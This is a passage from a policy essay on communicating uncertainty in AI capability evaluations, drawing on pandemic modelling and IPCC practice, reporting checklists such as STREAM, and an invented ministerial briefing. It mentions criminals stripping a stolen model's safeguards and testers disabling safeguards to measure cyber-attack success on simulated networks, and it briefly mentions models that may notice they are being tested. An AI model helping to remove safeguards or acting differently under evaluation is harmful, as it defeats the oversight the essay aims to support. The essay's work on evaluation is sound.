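| Situational awareness | Uncertain factors within a plausible range | Faster or slower growth in time horizons |
| Horizon scanning | Uncertain factors at their plausible extremes | Criminals steal a model and remove its safeguards |
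| Forecasting | Uncertain factors, with a probability for each scenario | Fast and slow trends combined into one forecast |
| Value of information | An action and an uncertain factor | Wide or restricted release, with defences that work or fail |

The last design shows whether an uncertainty matters to the decision. Suppose a government is considering whether a new model should go to everyone or only to selected companies. It estimates the total cost of each option, including damage from attacks and the benefits lost by restricting access:

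| | Defences work | Defences fail |
|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | £5 million | £100 million |
| Restrict access | £22 million | £50 million |

Wide release has the lower expected cost only if the chance that the defences fail is below about 25%. If the government puts that chance at 40%, it should restrict access, because wide release has an expected cost of £43 million and restriction about £33 million. If it could first find out whether the defences work, it would release widely if they do and restrict access if they don't, at an expected cost of 0.6 × £5 million + 0.4 × £50 million = £23 million. A test that settled the question would therefore be worth up to about £10 million.

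Runge and colleagues classified 17 rounds of scenarios from the US scenario hub. Six rounds compared the options for a decision under different assumptions about something uncertain, and in each of the six, the same option came out best under every assumption. This was reassuring for officials, but the researchers wondered whether the hub had picked the uncertainties that mattered most. In 2022, one round on booster vaccines led to a second, which examined whether releasing the boosters earlier would help. Officials were clearly using the results, though this does not show that their decisions improved.

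Governments also used scenarios to persuade people to stay at home, as Gerlee, Thorén and Saxne Jöud (2024) point out in *Evaluation and communication of pandemic scenarios*. A frightening projection may succeed at this and so prevent the outcome it projected. But Gerlee and colleagues warn that such a projection can damage trust in the long run if modellers do not fully explain its basis, and they want modellers to state the purpose as well as the assumptions.

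For AI, the nearest equivalent is a test repeated under different conditions. The AI Security Institute plans to add defenders to its simulated networks, and it could then test each combination of defence strength and attacker computing budget.

Time is one obstacle, since the US hub typically took about a month to design a round of scenarios, although it once took three days. Scenarios designed for a company deciding whether to release a model may also not help a hospital trying to protect its computers, because the hospital has to treat the company's decision as an uncertainty.

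### Confidence labels

Nguyen wants epidemic modellers to learn from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments. The IPCC's fifth assessment report used two scales. The likelihood scale defines words for probabilities, so "likely" means at least 66% and "very unlikely" means at most 10%. The confidence scale runs from very low to very high and describes how good the evidence is and how well its sources agree. Someone can be very confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but should have little confidence in the same estimate for a bent coin that nobody has tossed.

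The IPCC also corrected for weaknesses in its models. Under the highest emissions it considered, the models gave a 90% range for warming by the end of this century of 2.6 to 4.8°C. The IPCC knew that the models shared certain biases, so it called this range only "likely". That raised the stated chance of an outcome outside the range from 10% to as much as 34%.

METR also allowed for weaknesses in its calculations when it assessed Anthropic's pace of progress. It gave a wider range than its main benchmark analysis had, without a probability, whereas the IPCC kept the models' range and lowered the probability assigned to it.

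The closest AI equivalent to the IPCC's reports is the International AI Safety Report. Its 2026 edition mostly expresses confidence in prose, by describing the evidence, its gaps and where experts disagree. Prose can explain a judgement better than a label, but it makes findings harder to compare between chapters or editions. Undefined words are also a problem, as in March 2020, when SPI-M-O called some outcomes "likely" and others "very unlikely" without saying what probabilities it meant.

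Nguyen recommends the IPCC's method because the panel has refined it over several reports, but cites no evidence that ministers make better decisions with it. The IPCC also sometimes broke its own rules by giving probabilities for findings in which it had only medium confidence.

In AI evaluation, agreement between studies can be misleading, since several analyses of time horizons use the same METR data. A developer also has an interest in expressing high confidence that its own model is safe, so an outside evaluator should assign the confidence label or publish a separate one beside the developer's. In either case, the reasons for the label need to be public so that others can challenge them.

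### Charts tested on readers

Hadley, Rich and colleagues (2025), in *Visual preferences for communicating modelling*, interviewed 27 people who had produced or used COVID-19 models in 12 countries and Hong Kong. Fifteen were modellers, and the rest were advisers or policymakers. Nearly all wanted simple charts, but they disagreed about how to show uncertainty.

Many teams stopped drawing a central line because officials concentrated on its exact values. "We refused to show anyone a median!" one interviewee said. Modellers in New Zealand instead drew 10 to 15 possible courses of the epidemic, and found that these showed officials how much the outcome could vary. But in South Korea, officials shown several estimates wanted to know whether cases were going up or down, and the modellers switched to a single best estimate for the Omicron wave.

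Interviewees in Uganda and the UK said that officials understood doubling times more easily than R, because they did not have to remember what a value above or below 1 meant. But readers can still misunderstand what a familiar unit measures, as some have with METR's hours of human work.

The interviews recorded what people said they preferred, but people may prefer a chart that they misread. *Visualizing epidemiological models for policy* (Hadley, Holliman and colleagues, 2026) suggests measuring how quickly readers understand a chart and how accurately they remember it. It also calls for tools that let communications teams test charts before publication.

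Testing a chart on just ten officials can catch a common mistake. If 30% of officials would misread the chart, there is a 97% chance that at least one of the ten will. METR could ask ten officials what a 12-hour horizon means and rename the measure if several say the model works for 12 hours. Evaluators often have little time before a model's release, but they could test a standard chart once and keep using it. The people interviewed for the 2025 study also recommended a consistent format, because officials got used to it.

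The people who first see a chart often have to explain it to others, which Hadley and colleagues call "re-translation". A useful test would therefore have one official explain the chart to a colleague and then check what the colleague understood.

### Labelled error bars

AI companies often publish error bars without saying what the bars represent. According to Arawjo's *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, most of the bars in recent company charts show one standard error on each side of the score. Such a bar has about a 68% chance of containing the true value, but readers tend to assume the true value is almost certainly inside it.

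Suppose one model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly and another answers 91 of a different 100:

| Score | One standard error each side | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 83 | 79 to 87 | 74 to 89 |
| 91 | 88 to 94 | 84 to 95 |

The second model looks clearly better when judged by the shorter bars, which do not overlap, but the 95% intervals do, and a gap this large would occur about 9% of the time between equally good models. Overlap is only a rough guide, because when two 95% intervals of equal width just touch, a gap that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Readers who dismiss every overlapping pair will therefore miss some real differences.

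Arawjo proposes an error bar that is solid across the 95% interval and then fades out, so that readers do not treat the end of the interval as a sharp cutoff. In earlier experiments, people drew more accurate conclusions from fading bars than from ordinary ones. Arawjo has adapted the design for AI scores but does not report testing this version. Labelling the existing bars would be easier, and METR already does it.

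### Reporting checklists

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out a reporting standard for benchmark tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Under the standard, a developer explains what threat a test concerns, how it ran and scored the test, how the results led to its conclusion about risk, and what evidence would have changed that conclusion. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer shows it to an independent organisation, which publicly confirms having seen the detail.

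Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared three reports from spring 2025 with the standard. Of 23 criteria, at least one report met 16 at least partly, and none met the other seven. The missing items included sample questions, a full account of elicitation and the results that would have disproved the developer's conclusion. Individual tests did worse:

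| Report | Most criteria met, at least partly, for one test |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 11 of 20 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

Some of the omissions affected what readers could conclude. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini was ahead of the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly level with them on the others. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test that required picking one correct answer per question. On a harder version that required finding every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. Readers could not see this improvement from the easier version's scores, but the test's designers recommended the harder version only after OpenAI's report came out.

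All three reports came out before STREAM, so they provide a baseline for judging later reports but do not show whether the standard works. Reed and colleagues had helped write the standard they were applying, though they invited the companies to dispute their judgements. STREAM covers only how a test is reported, so a developer could meet every criterion and still have run a poor test.

Governments have begun to publish their own guidance. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments until 31 March 2026 on AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary guidance. The last of the draft's three stages covers analysing and reporting results, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). NIST is also taking comments until February 2027 on a draft about measuring uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's ability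 to do something.

In July 2026, Singapore's AI safety institute published *Best Practice*, a document by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US, Canada and the European Union. The document builds on the NIST draft and advises evaluators to report intervals, say whether safeguards were on, and disclose any sign that the model suspected a test. It also recommends that testers set some questions aside while they improve their prompts, because a score on the questions they practised with would be too high.

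However, the document does not cover how to interpret results, which is where readers most often misunderstand scores. It also leaves out tests of how a model tends to behave, and it refers readers elsewhere for the problems of testing AI agents. AISI's simulated networks and many of METR's tasks test agents, so the document is least complete for some of the results that governments worry about most.

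*What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department (ISED), covers interpretation in more detail. Under this guidance, evaluators should state which decision or use a test is meant to inform and disclose any ties to the developer. The guidance also distinguishes between the developer, trusted bodies such as governments, and the public, because each may need a different amount of detail. Liam Byrne made a similar distinction when he asked Anthropic to show the redacted evidence privately to his parliamentary committee.

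All of this guidance is voluntary. Developers are also in a hurry and may not want to give competitors useful details. But neither haste nor secrecy explains leaving out the number of questions or a published human score, since adding them takes very little time and reveals no secrets.

### An outside statistics regulator

A checklist helps a report's writer, but it cannot stop a minister from misquoting the report. In Britain, the Office for Statistics Regulation can correct such misuse in a public letter. It criticised the government's use of the worst-case scenario in November 2020, and its 2026 letter led the Covid-19 Inquiry to accept that the word "established" was too definitive.

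Those letters show that public criticism can get an official body to admit a mistake, but also that the process can be slow. The Inquiry's figure had been in the headlines for some time when the regulator objected. An AI regulator might have only a few days to object before the next model replaced the one in dispute.

METR already reviews some of Anthropic's claims, but it needs the company's permission to see the evidence. Parliamentary committees can question companies in public, though they lack the staff to check every system card. In the US, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation is badly placed to correct the Commerce Secretary when he exaggerates its findings, because it is part of his department.

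Britain could start without creating a new body, because its statistics regulator could write a similar letter when a minister misquotes the AI Security Institute. The regulator would need advisers who understand AI evaluations. Claims by companies would be harder to check. Neil Ferguson answered the regulator's question about the Inquiry's figure, but an AI company might refuse to answer such questions.

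### One result, two briefings

Suppose a government institute tests a new model on 40 simulated networks like those of small businesses, and the model takes over 14 of them. Here are two ways to tell a minister:

| | Poor version | Better version |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Testing has established that the new model can hack 35% of small businesses. | The new model took over 14 of 40 undefended, simulated small-business networks, compared with 6 for the best earlier model. |
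| Range | The true figure could be somewhat higher or lower. | On many more networks of this kind, its success rate would plausibly be between 22% and 50% (95% confidence interval). |
| Conditions | The tests took place in a controlled environment. | We switched off the model's safeguards, gave it access to each network and allowed it £500 of computing per attempt. |
| What the range omits | The results are subject to uncertainty and are not a forecast. | The range does not allow for active defenders, who would probably lower the success rate, or more skilled attackers, who could raise it. |
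| What would change the conclusion | Further research is needed. | We advise small firms to install security updates within a week, and will withdraw this advice only if the model takes over no more than two of the 40 networks when we switch on ordinary monitoring in January. |

The poor finding describes simulated networks as if they were real businesses. The better one gives the counts, so the minister can see that the test was small, and includes the earlier model's result to show how much has changed. It also puts the word "undefended" in the first sentence, because a journalist or official may repeat only that sentence.

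The minister can see from the numerical range how far the estimate might be wrong, whereas "somewhat higher or lower" could mean two percentage points or 40.

A minister can't tell from "a controlled environment" what the test conditions were. The better version shows that the testers removed safeguards that an ordinary user of the public model would face. It also gives the £500 budget, which shows that a small criminal group could afford to try.

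A general warning about uncertainty doesn't indicate whether the danger is larger or smaller than it looks. The better version lists two factors missing from the range and the direction in which each would probably shift the result. It leaves out the size of each shift because nobody has measured it.

The last change is the most important because "Further research is needed" gives the minister nothing to do and no date for a better answer. The better version recommends an action and states in advance what result would lead to its withdrawal. If the model took over two of the 40 defended networks, the 95% interval would be about 1% to 17%, entirely below the original range. Because the institute chose the threshold before seeing the new result, neither the institute nor the developer could easily change it afterwards.

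### Caveats and delay

Some officials may do nothing when given a fuller account of uncertainty. In the interviews by Hadley and colleagues, decision-makers from Hong Kong and mainland China said wide intervals confused them, and they often asked for estimates they could act on. Advisers in New Zealand spoke of "crayon diagrams", with ranges so wide that someone could have drawn them with a crayon. An Australian interviewee said policymakers saw too much scientific detail as useless.

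These complaints are a good reason to leave out detail that officials cannot use, but they do not show that officials prefer false precision. Australian modellers gave officials the probability that intensive care use would exceed the level of an earlier Omicron wave. That figure includes the uncertainty and relates it to the number of beds a hospital might need.

Nguyen considers the objection that modellers in March 2020 should have aimed to prompt action, and that caveats would have weakened their message. He replies that modellers can often widen a range until they are highly confident in it, and that even the wider range may justify action. In the invented briefing, updating software quickly may be sensible whether the model's success rate is 22% or 50%.

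A caveat can also make a threat look larger. Nguyen cites IPCC projections of sea-level rise that scientists knew were too low because the models left out a known cause. Explaining that omission would have strengthened the case for action.

Interested parties are a harder problem, because a company that opposes a restriction could quote the sentence about missing defenders and argue that the government should wait for a better test. But leaving the sentence out would not help for long, because the company's own experts would notice the gap and could accuse the institute of hiding it. Concealment can also cause delay. McCaslin and colleagues point to the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about the painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug came off the market.

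The government can respond by estimating the value of the missing information. In the earlier example, a test of the defences was worth up to £10 million. If waiting for it would cost more than that, the government should restrict access now, even if the test would settle the question. The briefing also has to specify what happens if the test never takes place. Its advice stands unless the January result meets the threshold, so a developer could not get the advice withdrawn by refusing to provide the model.
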